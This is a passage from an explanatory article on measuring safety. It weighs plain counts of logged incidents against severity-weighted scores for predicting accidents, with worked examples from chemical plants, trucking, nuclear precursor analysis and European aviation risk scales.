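# Counts versus severity-weighted scores for predicting accidents from logged incidents

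## What a count and a severity-weighted score measure

Airlines, truck companies, chemical plants and other organisations that run hazardous operations log what goes wrong from day to day. An *incident* is a logged event that broke a rule or could have caused harm, whether or not it did. Examples include speeding offences, small leaks and *near misses*, in which something went wrong but nobody got hurt. An *accident* is a later harmful event, such as a crash or an explosion, that the organisation wants to predict from the log.

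A long log is hard to act on in raw form, so managers and regulators regularly compute a *risk indicator* from it, a number that helps them decide whether to step in. They can count the incidents, or they can add them up with heavier weights for the worse ones. AI developers who log incidents involving their own systems face the same choice. Texas's transport department switched from the total number of crashes to a severity-weighted figure after 31 March 2025 in the tool its engineers use to score road designs (TxDOT, 2025).

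### One log, two rankings

Suppose two operators keep logs over the same year. Operator A logs 40 minor incidents and no severe one. Operator B logs 10 minor incidents and 2 severe ones. Write n_k for the number of incidents in severity class k. The *count* is

N = Σ n_k

which comes to 40 for A and 12 for B. The *severity-weighted score* multiplies the number in each class by a weight w_k before adding:

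S = Σ w_k n_k

If a minor incident has a weight of 1 and a severe one has a weight of w, A scores 40 for any value of w, and B scores 10 + 2w.

| Weight of a severe incident | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 40 | 12 |
| 9 | 40 | 28 |
| 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 27 | 40 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2,010 |

B scores worse than A if a severe incident weighs more than 15 minor ones. This break-even weight is A's 30 extra minor incidents divided by B's 2 extra severe ones, so it depends heavily on very few events. If B had only one extra severe incident, the break-even weight would be 30, and if it had three, it would be 10. Using a count also involves choosing weights, because a count is the score with every weight set to one.

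Published scales give a death weights both above and below 15. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, scores the more serious leaks, fires and explosions at industrial plants in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). Each kind of consequence earns 1, 3, 9 or 27 points. A fire that costs the company between $100,000 and $1 million earns 1 point, and the death of one employee earns 9. Forty such fires therefore outscore ten fires plus two separate deaths, by 40 points to 28, if the deaths came with no other damage that earns points. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022), by the ExxonMobil researchers Paiva and Tewari, uses a far steeper scale: 0 for a near miss, 1 for an injury that needs only first aid, then 10, 100, 1,000 for a death and 10,000 for several deaths. Paiva and Tewari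 concede that the units are rather arbitrary. On their scale, B's two deaths would far outscore A's whole log.

### What a weight stands for

A severity weight can measure the harm an incident did, the blame it deserves, or the chance that such an event leads to an accident. It is hard to say which scale is better without knowing which of these the weight should measure.

Both scales above measure harm loosely. CCPS's cost bands rise tenfold at each step, but its points rise only threefold, so a $100 million fire costs a thousand times as much as a $100,000 fire and gets 27 times the points. A score can also measure either *actual severity*, the harm an incident did, or *potential severity*, the harm it could plausibly have done. A steel beam that slips off a crane and lands on empty ground has an actual severity of zero, but it could have killed someone. Paiva and Tewari give every incident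 a level of each kind. If one applied their loss values to both levels, the beam would have a weight of 0 for actual severity and 1,000 for potential severity.

A weight for chance reflects how many more accidents to expect after an incident of a given type. Some incidents deserve such a weight because they are *precursors*, which contain part of the chain of events leading to an accident, as failing brakes do. Others deserve it because they tend to happen to careless operators. The US regulator of truck companies uses such weights to score the violations that roadside inspectors find. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), an expert review of that scoring system, describes a violation's severity as "an assessment of how relevant a violation is to future crash frequency". The system also scores past crashes separately and weights them by how severe they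 were, so "severity" there refers to harm rather than chance.

Penalty points for drivers tend to measure blame, because lawmakers grade them by the seriousness of the offence, partly to punish and deter. A driver's total is called a *demerit score*.

An incident's severity can mean how much blame it deserves, how much harm it did, or how strongly it warns of future accidents, and an incident can be severe in one sense but not the others. An engineer who forges a maintenance record deserves a lot of blame, although the forgery itself hurts nobody. A freak gust that topples a scaffold and breaks a worker's leg does harm, but nobody is to blame, and it may have no bearing on next year's accidents. A hairline crack that a mechanic finds in time has done no harm and may be nobody's fault, yet it could be the best warning in the log.

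Experts, lawmakers or convention set *fixed weights* in advance, and the weights can have any of these meanings. *Fitted weights* are estimates of how well each type of incident predicted past accidents. If the analyst fits them to the number of accidents, they measure the chance of an accident.

### Number of accidents or total harm

The right weight also depends on what the score has to predict. An organisation may want to know how many accidents will follow, or it may want to know how much harm they will do in total. Let p_k be the number of later accidents to expect for each incident of class k, and h_k the average harm of those accidents. Then

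expected accidents = Σ p_k n_k

expected harm = Σ p_k h_k n_k

The ideal weight is p_k for predicting the number of accidents and p_k × h_k for predicting total harm, where h_k is the harm of the future accident. The harm done by the logged incident and the blame for it matter only if they help estimate p_k or h_k.

If a severe incident at either of the two operators goes with five times as many later accidents as a minor one, its weight is 5, well under the break-even of 15, and we should expect twice as many accidents at A as at B (40 units against 20). If the accidents that follow severe incidents also do ten times as much harm each, the weight for harm is 50, and we should expect almost three times as much harm at B as at A (110 units against 40). A regulator could therefore correctly rank A worse for the number of accidents and B worse for harm, using the same log and the same assumptions.

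Under the procedure in the *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), an American reference work, road engineers first decide whether they want to reduce the number of crashes or to find sites with a particular type or severity of crash, and then pick a measure.

The two targets can rank areas of work in opposite orders. Paiva and Tewari's simulated workplace has seven areas. In one, which they compare to walking around the site, workers do 17 tasks a day, and incidents are frequent but never fatal. In another, likened to crane lifting, workers do 5 tasks a day, and one incident in ten kills somebody. When no safety observers are at work and behaviour has slipped to its worst level, the walking area produces about eight times as many incidents as the crane area, but the crane area produces about ten times the expected loss (both figures follow from the paper's parameters by arithmetic).

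Paiva and Tewari then sent five observers a day into these areas under various rules and ran the simulated year 100 times. Sending observers where the most incidents had occurred in the past 30 days reduced the total number of incidents. But it led to a higher daily probability of a death than sending them at random, and about the same expected loss. Sending them where the worst recent incident had occurred did better than following counts on both measures. Paiva and Tewari are right to caution against a general conclusion about which rule is better, since they invented the parameters and built in fixed differences in severity between the areas. Their severity rule also used only the single worst incident rather than a weighted sum. In one run, the counting rule had the fewest incidents at nearly every severity level. This may be the more useful result, because a real company has only one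 history and could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from that one.

### Exposure and luck

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as miles, flights, inspections or AI agent sessions. Dividing the count N by exposure E gives the *incident rate*, N / E, and dividing the severity-weighted score S by E gives a weighted rate, S / E. CCPS publishes formulas for both rates per 200,000 working hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

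Exposure can matter more than the weights do. Suppose A's staff worked 400,000 hours and B's 100,000. Per 200,000 hours, A had 20 incidents and B had 24, so B now looks worse even on a plain count, and the break-even weight of 15 has dropped to zero. The US highway guide *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* has a similar example with three imaginary road sites:

| Site | Crashes per year | Vehicles per day | Rank by count | Rank by rate |
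|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |

Failing to control for exposure makes rankings unfair and, worse, makes any count taken from a log predict accidents to some degree, because the count roughly measures how busy the operator was. A truck company that drives more miles is inspected more often and collects more violations, and it also has more crashes. Its violations would predict its crashes even if they had nothing to do with how safely its drivers drove.

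Dividing by exposure is the simplest remedy, but it assumes that accidents rise in a straight line with activity, which is often untrue on roads. Analysts can instead fit a curve to similar sites and look for those above it. In the three-site example, only site 1 lies above the curve, whereas a straight line would have wrongly flagged site 2 as well. *Evaluation of Four Network Screening Performance Measures* (Gross, Harmon and colleagues, 2016) compared four ways of ranking intersections in New Hampshire. It proposed improvements for 35 top-ranked sites and estimated what they would be worth. The list based on crash rates had the lowest estimated benefit and return on investment, below even the list based on raw crash counts. The study covered only one state and estimated the benefits on paper, but the result makes sense. A rate measures the danger per unit of activity, and a quiet, dangerous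 junction may have few crashes to prevent. Analysts should therefore adjust for exposure when judging how carefully an operator works, but they have to include it when forecasting the operator's total number of accidents.

Luck is the other complication. If events occur independently of one another at a steady average of λ per period, the *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them as λ^k e^(−λ) / k!. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 40 typically strays from that by about 6, and a count that averages 2 strays by about 1.4. An operator that averages two severe incidents a year will therefore log none at all in roughly one year out of seven, and A's clean record on severe incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. (Real incidents are not always independent, and a single bad repair can cause a whole cluster of them.)

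### How to test a measure

*Predictive validity* is how well a measure taken in one period sorts people, firms or systems by their accidents in a later period. In *Relationship between Demerit Points Accrual and Crash Involvement*, Diamantopoulou, Cameron and colleagues (1997) compared drivers' offences in the Australian state of Victoria in 1991–92 with the same drivers' crashes in 1993–94. Using the same two years for both would have made the test partly circular, because a crash often leads the police to charge the driver with an offence.

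The gap also exposes lucky and unlucky streaks. A site or driver with an unusually bad record in one period tends to have a more ordinary one in the next, even if nobody intervenes, an effect called *regression to the mean*. A measure that only picked out bad luck in the first period will perform much worse in the second.

One way to compare the results is to divide the later accident rate of the highest-scoring group by the rate for everyone. In the Victorian study, the top 1% of drivers under the best models had 4.4 times the crash risk of all drivers. Another way is to measure what share of a high-scoring group later had an accident. When a model used drivers' personal details, earlier crashes and licence suspensions, but not their other offences, 7.3% of the 500 drivers it scored highest later crashed. Adding detailed offence records raised that to 12.4%, against 0.76% among all drivers.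 This is a large improvement, but about 438 of the 500 highest-scoring drivers still did not crash.

Model fit measures how probable a statistical model makes the accidents that happened, across the whole population of low and high scorers. Adding offence records in any form improved the fit of the Victorian model by far more than chance would explain. But in a large database, even a very small improvement can be more than chance would explain, and an agency that can investigate only 500 drivers will care more about which drivers score in the top 500.

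Any comparison of the count and the weighted score must test both against the same later accidents, with the same controls for exposure. Diamantopoulou and colleagues controlled for age, sex, place of residence and licence type, but their variables did not include distance driven. Some of the predictive power they found in offences may therefore reflect how far people drove.

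## The case for counting events

The main argument for plain counts is that chance affects them less than it affects severity-weighted scores. Severe incidents are rare, so a score that weights them heavily can vary widely from year to year even if safety hasn't changed. A count includes every incident in the log, and most are minor, so a few severe ones have little effect on it. People can accept this argument and still think some incidents are more serious than others.

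### How weights add noise

Suppose the number of incidents in each class follows its own Poisson distribution with mean λ_k, and the classes are independent of one another. The severity-weighted score S = Σ w_k n_k then has

mean = Σ w_k λ_k

variance = Σ w_k² λ_k

*Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications* (Bohm and Zech, 2013) gives both formulas for use in particle experiments and points out that the same mathematics describes an insurer's total bill for car accidents of varying cost.

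The weights enter the variance squared. A severe incident with a weight of 10 adds 10 times as much to the score as a minor one, but 100 times as much to the variance. Bohm and Zech also work out how many unweighted events would have the same relative error as the weighted sum:

equivalent number of events = (Σ w_k λ_k)² / Σ w_k² λ_k

If an operator can expect 96 minor incidents and 4 severe ones in a year, and a severe incident has a weight of 10, the mean score is 96 + 10 × 4 = 136 and the variance is 96 + 100 × 4 = 496. The score typically differs from its mean by the square root of 496, about 22, which is 16% of the mean.

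| Weight of a severe incident | Mean score | Typical error | Relative error | As noisy as a count of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 events |
| 5 | 116 | 14 | 12% | 69 events |
| 10 | 136 | 22 | 16% | 37 events |
| 100 | 496 | 200 | 40% | 6 events |

At a weight of 100, the 4 severe incidents account for 99.8% of the score's variance, and the other 96 entries account for 0.2%. By chance, about one year in four will have two or fewer severe incidents, and about one year in five will have six or more. The score will be around 300 in a year with two and around 700 in a year with six.

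This makes it hard to notice real changes. A manager who compares two years might ignore any difference smaller than twice its usual scatter. The count would then have to change by about 28% for the manager to notice, the score with a weight of 10 by about 46%, and the score with a weight of 100 by about 114%. For a smaller operator with a tenth of the activity, and so about 10 incidents a year, the relative errors grow to 32% for the count, 52% for a weight of 10 and 128% for a weight of 100.

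Mild weights add little noise. Bohm and Zech calculate that 50 events with weights spread evenly between 1 and 2 are about as informative as 48 unweighted ones. If four-fifths of the events have a weight of 1 and one-fifth have a weight of 10, the 50 are only about as informative as 19. So the noise argument is strong against a scale that rises tenfold at each step, like Paiva and Tewari's, but weak against one that only doubles or triples the weight of a severe incident.

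### Why minor incidents can be the better evidence

Low noise helps only if the count measures the right thing, so defenders of counts also need to assume that incidents of all classes have common causes. Suppose that overwork or poor maintenance raises or lowers every class in the same proportion, so that 4% of incidents are severe at good and bad operators alike. Bohm and Zech show that independent Poisson counts are mathematically the same as a two-step process, in which chance first sets the total and then divides it among the classes with fixed probabilities. In this example, only the total depends on how bad the operator is. The split between minor and severe incidents is random, so weighting severe incidents heavily adds noise to the score.

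This is true even if severe incidents are far more dangerous. Suppose one in 10 severe incidents turns into an accident, compared with one in 1,000 minor incidents. The operator above should then expect about 0.5 accidents a year. An analyst could estimate that figure by multiplying the number of incidents in each class by that class's chance of an accident, which gives a severe incident 100 times the weight of a minor one and has a relative error of 40%. Multiplying the total count by the average chance of an accident, about 0.5%, gives the same answer on average with a relative error of 10%. The count is more accurate because next year's accidents will come from next year's incidents, and the total is the best guide to how many incidents there will be.

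The analyst has to know the usual mix of severity classes, perhaps from an industry-wide log, and the mix has to be much the same everywhere. If bad operators have a higher share of severe incidents, the mix also contains information, which a plain count leaves out.

### Equal weights in prediction research

Psychologists argued over a similar choice in the 1970s. They were predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores, using a *linear model*, which multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. *Regression* finds the weights that best fit past data, but the models did surprisingly well when researchers skipped regression and made all the weights equal.

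Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected comparisons of several ways to set the weights. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers tested the regression weights on people whose data they had not used to fit them.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression weights | Weights inferred from experts |
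|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 and 0.43 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Dawes lists the graduate grades as two studies because two panels of judges predicted them, but both used the same 90 students. Equal weights therefore beat regression in two sets of data and lost in one, so the evidence for them is weaker than it looks in the original table. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The psychiatric study, where equal weights lost, had 78 patients per predictor, while the study of grades had 9 students per predictor.

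The last column may matter more for incident logs, because experts usually set severity weights. Researchers worked out the weights each judge seemed to be using and applied them consistently. Equal weights did better every time, and also in a fifth study, of artificial shapes with known values. Dawes and Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each predictor counted for or against. On average, these did about as well as the experts' weights. But the judges were rating individual cases, and a committee writing a severity scale might do better.

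One of Dawes's examples comes close to an incident log. One partner in each of 42 married couples recorded how often the couple made love and how often they argued. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The prediction was based on unweighted counts, so a serious argument counted the same as a minor one. However, the records described how happy the couples already were, which is easier than forecasting. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story and warns that keeping the tally may affect the marriage.

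### Why equal weights lose so little

Small errors in the weights reduce accuracy very little, because the loss grows with the square of the error. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives an example with one predictor whose correct weight, after scaling, is 0.9. Using any weight between 0.8 and 1 loses at most 1% of the variation in the outcome. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the weights near their best values hardly change the predictions.

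Wainer then tried to prove the point for several predictors. Suppose k uncorrelated predictors have correct weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and an analyst sets them all to 0.5. According to Wainer's theorem, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome, or about 2% with two predictors. The proof contains a slip. Replacing weights spread evenly over that range with 0.5 gives an average squared error of 1/48 per weight, so the loss should be k/48, which is still small at about 4% with two predictors.

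A worse problem is that the theorem covers very few cases. *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) shows that the theorem's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors. Each uncorrelated predictor with a weight of around 0.5 explains about a quarter of the outcome, so four of them would have to explain more than all of it. Wainer had concluded that unequal weights are needed only in "a very rare situation", but he softened this view in 1978, as *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (Laughlin, 1979) acknowledges.

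Einhorn and Hogarth had made a more careful case in 1975. According to Wainer, they argued that equal weights do not have to be estimated from data, cannot be distorted by outliers, and often predict new cases better than regression does. But they did not recommend equal weights where a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differed. They also calculated how badly equal weights can do, and McClelland (1978) restates their result for two predictors in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. If the predictors are uncorrelated, an equally weighted score correlates 0.89 with the ideal score when one true weight is three times the other, and 0.83 when it is five times. The correlation never falls below 0.71, even if one predictor is useless. It is higher if the predictors are positively correlated.

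For many uncorrelated predictors of similar spread, Rozeboom gives a simple formula. The squared correlation between the equally weighted score and the ideal one is

1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the ideal weights divided by their average. With weights spread evenly between 1 and 3, this comes to about 92%. With nine types of incident that deserve a weight of 1 and a tenth that deserves 10, it comes to only 33%. Correlation among the types is a great help. If every pair of the ten types had a correlation of 0.2, the 33% would rise to about 63%, because each type would partly stand in for the others.

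Equal weights therefore do nearly as well as ideal ones if every weight has the correct sign, the predictors tend to rise and fall together, and no small group of predictors should have much larger weights than the rest. If data are also scarce, equal weights can do better than regression.

The psychologists gave equal weights to *standardised* predictors, meaning that they first divided each one by its standard deviation. Their findings therefore don't apply directly to a plain count of incidents, which skips this step. Dawes warns that adding unlike variables without it would be "nonsensical". In the log with 96 minor and 4 severe incidents, chance alone gives the two classes standard deviations of about 9.8 and 2. Dividing by these gives each severe incident a weight of about 5 relative to a minor one. Taken literally, the research supports using that weight here, which raises the relative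 error only from 10% to 12%. Its more general lesson is that crude weights are good enough. Rozeboom, who did not favour equal weighting, thought that analysts could usually round their weights to small whole numbers and that a second digit was a waste of effort.

These studies also predicted exam results and diagnoses rather than accidents. Researchers have since run more direct tests using the convictions of Ontario drivers and the violations of American truck companies.

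### Practical advantages

Counting logged incidents doesn't require anyone to rate their severity. Raters often disagree about severity, and on a steep scale each disagreement can change the score substantially. If a severe incident has a weight of 100, reclassifying one as minor cuts the operator's average score of 496 by a fifth but doesn't change the count. However, someone still has to decide which events to log, and that is also a severity judgement because events below the threshold get a weight of zero.

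Auditors can check a count by counting again and estimate its error by taking its square root. To do either for a weighted score, they need the number of incidents in each class and the weights used at the time.

Changes in a count are also easier to explain. If a count rises by 40, there are 40 more reports to read. If a score that weights each severe incident as 10 minor ones rises by 40, the cause could be 40 extra minor incidents, 4 extra severe ones or some mixture. Revising the weights can also change the score when the incidents themselves haven't changed. An organisation can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the number of incidents in each class next to the score, but then the score is only worth including if it adds something to those counts.

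### When counting fails

The main objection to counts is that one rare type of incident may predict accidents far better than everything else in the log. The floor of 0.71 doesn't apply here, because it holds only for standardised predictors. Suppose the numbers of minor and severe incidents are uncorrelated across operators, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 2. If a severe incident should count 10 times as much as a minor one, the plain count has a correlation of 0.61 with the ideal score. If it should count 100 times as much, the correlation is 0.25.

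Whether the count or the score gives better warning depends on what goes wrong. For the operator with 96 minor and 4 severe incidents, the table shows the rise in each measure as a multiple of its typical error.

| Measure | All incidents rise by 30% | Severe incidents double, minor ones stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Score with a weight of 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Score with a weight of 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

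The count is easily the best at detecting a general decline, but it barely detects a problem that affects only severe incidents. A weight of 100 has the opposite strengths. A weight of 10 is a fair compromise for an organisation that does not know which kind of problem to expect, and this is perhaps the best argument against using only a plain count.

Counts do worst if severe incidents become more common as minor ones become rarer. McClelland's main objection to equal weights was that the attributes people consider in a decision are often negatively correlated in this way, as low price and high quality are. When two attributes had a correlation of −0.93 and the true weight of one was three times that of the other, equal weights captured only about 12% of the variation in the ideal score. An incident log could have a similar problem. Airline crews who abandon more unsteady landings log more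 minor incidents, but may have fewer hard landings as a result. If a new manager discouraged them from abandoning landings, the count could fall even though the flying got worse.

If minor incidents fall from 96 to 80 while severe ones rise from 4 to 8, the total count drops by 12%, but a score that weights each severe incident as 10 minor ones rises by 18%. A manager who saw only the count would think safety had improved.

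Defenders of counting usually suggest keeping a separate count of severe incidents next to the total. This addresses the worst problem with a total count without requiring anyone to decide how many minor incidents equal a severe one. It doesn't settle how to rank two operators when one has more incidents in total and the other has more severe ones. The separate count will be noisy, but people can allow for that if they see it on its own. An operator that averages 4 severe incidents a year will have 8 or more by chance about one year in twenty, which is rare enough to justify reading every severe incident report from such a year.

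## The case for weighting events by severity

A plain count gives a scratched wing and a near collision the same value, although the near collision came much closer to killing people. Weights can correct for this. Suppose an operator can expect λ_k incidents of type k next year, and each has a probability p_k of turning into an accident. That type will then lead to p_k λ_k accidents on average, so 200 incidents with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each will lead to 0.2. Adding up the types gives

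expected accidents = Σ p_k λ_k

The sum is correct even if incidents come in clusters, because expected values add whether or not events are independent. Nobody knows λ_k in advance, but this year's count, n_k, is an obvious estimate. Substituting it gives Σ p_k n_k, a severity-weighted score with weights p_k. A forecast of harm uses the weights p_k × h_k, as before.

### How equal weights mislead

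If one in 1,000 minor incidents and one in 10 severe ones again becomes an accident, the operator with 96 minor incidents and 4 severe ones a year should expect 0.096 accidents from minor incidents and 0.4 from severe ones. Multiplying the incident count by the average chance of an accident gives the right number of expected accidents, but implies that 96% of the danger comes from minor incidents, when 81% comes from severe ones. Halving the number of severe incidents would prevent 0.2 accidents a year, compared with about 0.05 for minor ones, so a manager who used the count to decide what to fix could easily prioritize the wrong incidents.

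The total is also misleading if the mix of incidents differs between operators. Suppose two operators each expect 100 incidents a year, of which 4 are severe at the first and 8 at the second. The second should expect 80% more accidents, even though their expected counts are equal. The table shows how much worse the second operator looks with different weights.

| Weight of a severe incident | Second operator's score divided by the first's |
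|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 1.54 |
| 100 (correct) | 1.80 |
| 300 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 |

Here, a weight that is three times too high or too low is still a better guess about p_k than equal weights are, even though critics often call severity weights arbitrary.

Heavy weights add noise, so they help only if operators' mixes of severe and minor incidents differ enough. With 100 incidents a year and the correct weight of 100, the weighted score forecasts accidents better than the count if operators' true rates of severe incidents typically differ from the average by more than about half. With 1,000 incidents a year, a typical difference of about 16% is enough. Weights therefore suit an industry regulator or a large airline better than a small firm with a short log.

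### Demerits in factories

Manufacturers have rated defects by seriousness since at least the 1920s. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described one such rating in *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928). The Bell System, which ran most American telephone services, used it to check the quality of incoming equipment and also found it useful for judging individual operators' work. *Statistical methods in quality control X. Classification of defects and quality rating* (1946) explains that the percentage of defective units is usually an adequate measure for simple products, but not for products with many characteristics to inspect. That percentage would count a telephone with a scratched case the same as one that gives its user an electric shock.

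Quality-control textbooks commonly use a scale of 100 demerits for a very serious defect, 50 for a serious one, 10 for a moderately serious one and 1 for a minor one. A defect that could injure the user counts as very serious. If inspectors examine 50 telephones and find one very serious defect, two moderately serious ones and 15 minor ones, the total is 100 + 20 + 15 = 135 demerits, or 2.7 per telephone.

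These weights mostly measure the trouble a defect would cause the customer, which is closer to harm than to the chance of an accident. Unlike most organisations that keep incident logs, factories choose which units to inspect, so they know the exposure exactly and don't rely on workers to report their own mistakes.

### Precursors to a nuclear accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to using p_k itself as a weight. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, it set up a programme to find incidents that could have led to *core damage*, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score these incidents.

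An initial screening removes about 85% of incident reports from plants. For the rest, analysts may use a quick calculation to rule out a serious risk. If they can't, they turn to a computer model of the plant that gives the probability of core damage from various combinations of failures, and adjust it to match what happened. If the reactor shut down suddenly or lost its outside power supply, they calculate the probability of core damage after such an event. If equipment was broken but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate the extra probability of core damage over the time the equipment was out of action. If both apply, they use the higher figure.

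The NRC generally counts an incident as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million. It calls the incident an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracks in the nozzles around its control rods, damage to the head of its reactor vessel, an emergency sump that debris could have clogged, and cooling pumps that might have failed. Analysts put the combined probability of core damage from these problems at 6 in 1,000, although no core damage occurred.

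A more dramatic event can score much lower. At the Waterford plant in 2024, a transformer caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the flames. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the event a score of 6 in a million, a thousandth of the score for Davis-Besse. This was below the threshold for that type of event at Waterford, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

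Scoring each event individually also lets analysts account for overlapping outages, which counts and fixed weights for each type of event don't reflect. If one backup generator is broken for a month, for example, the risk is much higher on any days when the other is out for maintenance. NRC analysts look for such overlaps and score the outages together, though they can miss some because plants usually don't have to report the failure of a single generator or pump if others can do the same job.

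The NRC combines the scores into an index of the average risk per plant from each year's precursors. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both involving a loss of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two therefore had about 67 times the risk of one of the other 72. Neither the rate of precursors nor the index had a statistically significant trend over the decade.

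Because the scores are probabilities, their sum is the expected number of cases of core damage. Scores of 0.001 and 0.003, for example, add up to 0.004 expected cases. But the scores depend on the plant models, most of which leave out fires and floods inside the plant. The NRC only began including earthquakes in all analyses of broken equipment in 2018, and high winds in 2020, so a recent failure can score higher than an identical older one. The scores are also hard to check against outcomes, because no American power reactor has had a core damage accident since Three Mile Island.

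### The European aviation scale

Airlines and aviation authorities deal with too many incidents to build a model for each. The European Risk Classification Scheme lets them estimate the risk of each one with a few standard questions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) made the scheme law from January 2021.

An analyst first decides what type of accident the incident would most likely have become, such as a mid-air collision or a plane leaving the runway. The analyst then uses mainly the aircraft's size and whether it was near a populated area to estimate how many people could have died. The accident type and this estimate together determine a severity letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for a single death or substantial damage to the aircraft, and E for lesser injuries or damage.

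Next, the analyst estimates how close the incident came to that accident by looking at eight barriers.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design and maintenance of aircraft and equipment | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| Warning systems | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 |
| Low energy (for some types of accident only) | 1 |

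The analyst adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and any later barriers that were still intact. Every two points in that total add one point to a barrier score, which runs from 0 (the accident happened) to 9.

Suppose two airliners, each carrying more than 100 people, nearly collide, and a pilot swerves at the last moment. The severity is X. Late recovery stopped the accident, and only protections come after it, so the weights add up to 1 or 2 and the barrier score is 1. The incident is therefore an X1, one of the nine high-risk scores in the matrix in *The common European risk classification scheme*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

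Each combination also has a number, so analysts can add up incidents. An actual accident is worth 1,000,000 at severity X, 500,000 at S, 100,000 at M, 10,000 at I and 1,000 at E. Each extra point on the barrier score divides this by ten, so an X1 is worth 100,000. The severity numbers rise roughly in line with deaths, since M, S and X are worth 10, 50 and 100 times as much as a single death. The scale is therefore a rough version of p_k × h_k, the correct weight for forecasting harm.

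But the regulation includes no accident data to support these numbers. Two points of barrier weight divide the score by ten, so anyone using the scale assumes that late recovery reduces the chance of an accident about threefold, a warning system about thirtyfold and good design about three-hundredfold. These ratios might be roughly right or far off.

### When a near miss should outscore an accident

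An incident's actual severity often depends on luck. Suppose one crane incident in ten kills somebody, and a site has five such incidents a year. There is a 59% chance that nobody dies in a given year, in which case a score based on deaths would be zero. A score based on potential severity would still include all five incidents.

*A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) describes an example from EASA's 2018 safety review. Officials traditionally classify a near miss between two planes in flight as a serious incident. If a ground vehicle hits a plane and causes substantial damage, they classify it as an accident, although EASA considered the near miss riskier. On the scale that later became law, the near miss scores 100,000, even if nobody is hurt. The ground collision scores 10,000, or 1,000 if the analyst puts it in the lowest severity class.

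A near miss gets a high score only if it is very close. If a warning system had alerted the pilots earlier and both later barriers were intact, the weights would add up to 5 and the near miss would be an X3, worth only 1,000. The scheme therefore doesn't give every incident involving an airliner a high score just because a crash would kill many people.

Almost any incident could kill somebody if everything else went wrong, so an incident's weight should reflect how likely that is. If one dropped beam in 20 kills somebody and a death has a weight of 1,000, each dropped beam should have a weight of 50. A beam that hurts nobody would get 0 if weighted by actual severity and 1,000 if weighted by potential severity.

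Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, take a similar approach. They use both kinds of severity to estimate how often each hazard will cause each level of injury, then multiply these estimates by the loss at each level. A near miss still provides information about the risk of death, but it does not count as a death.

### What the European total means

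EASA adds up the scores to rank types of accident. It described the total as a measure of how far the incidents were from the worst possible outcome, which gives analysts a common basis for comparison. But it cautioned in its 2017 safety review that the total is "not a risk estimation per se" (quoted in Werfelman, 2017, *Keeping Score*).

In the same review, planes leaving the runway ranked first for 2015–16, with 14 high-risk cases, ahead of losses of control in flight, with 12. Over ten years, however, losses of control had caused six fatal accidents and planes leaving the runway had caused one. This doesn't prove the ranking wrong, because the periods differ and a score that includes near misses could reveal a danger before it kills anybody. But a high total is not a forecast of deaths, and it also depends on how many flights there were and how many incidents people reported.

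The 2020 regulation is less cautious. It calls each number a "value of risk magnitude" and says that authorities should be able to use combined data to compare the risk of different types of accident. EASA's earlier caution still seems right, because the numbers did not become more accurate when they became official.

### An index chosen for stability

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, has tried a different way of choosing weights. *Composite risk index* (Pejovic, 2020) describes an index for comparing the safety of air traffic management between countries. EUROCONTROL's experts first agreed on a range for each weight by brainstorming and voting. A computer then searched within those ranges for the combination that made countries' scores vary least from year to year.

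| Type of event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accident | 0.546 |
| Planes too close together, serious | 0.112 |
| Planes too close together, major | 0.091 |
| Planes too close together, significant | 0.011 |
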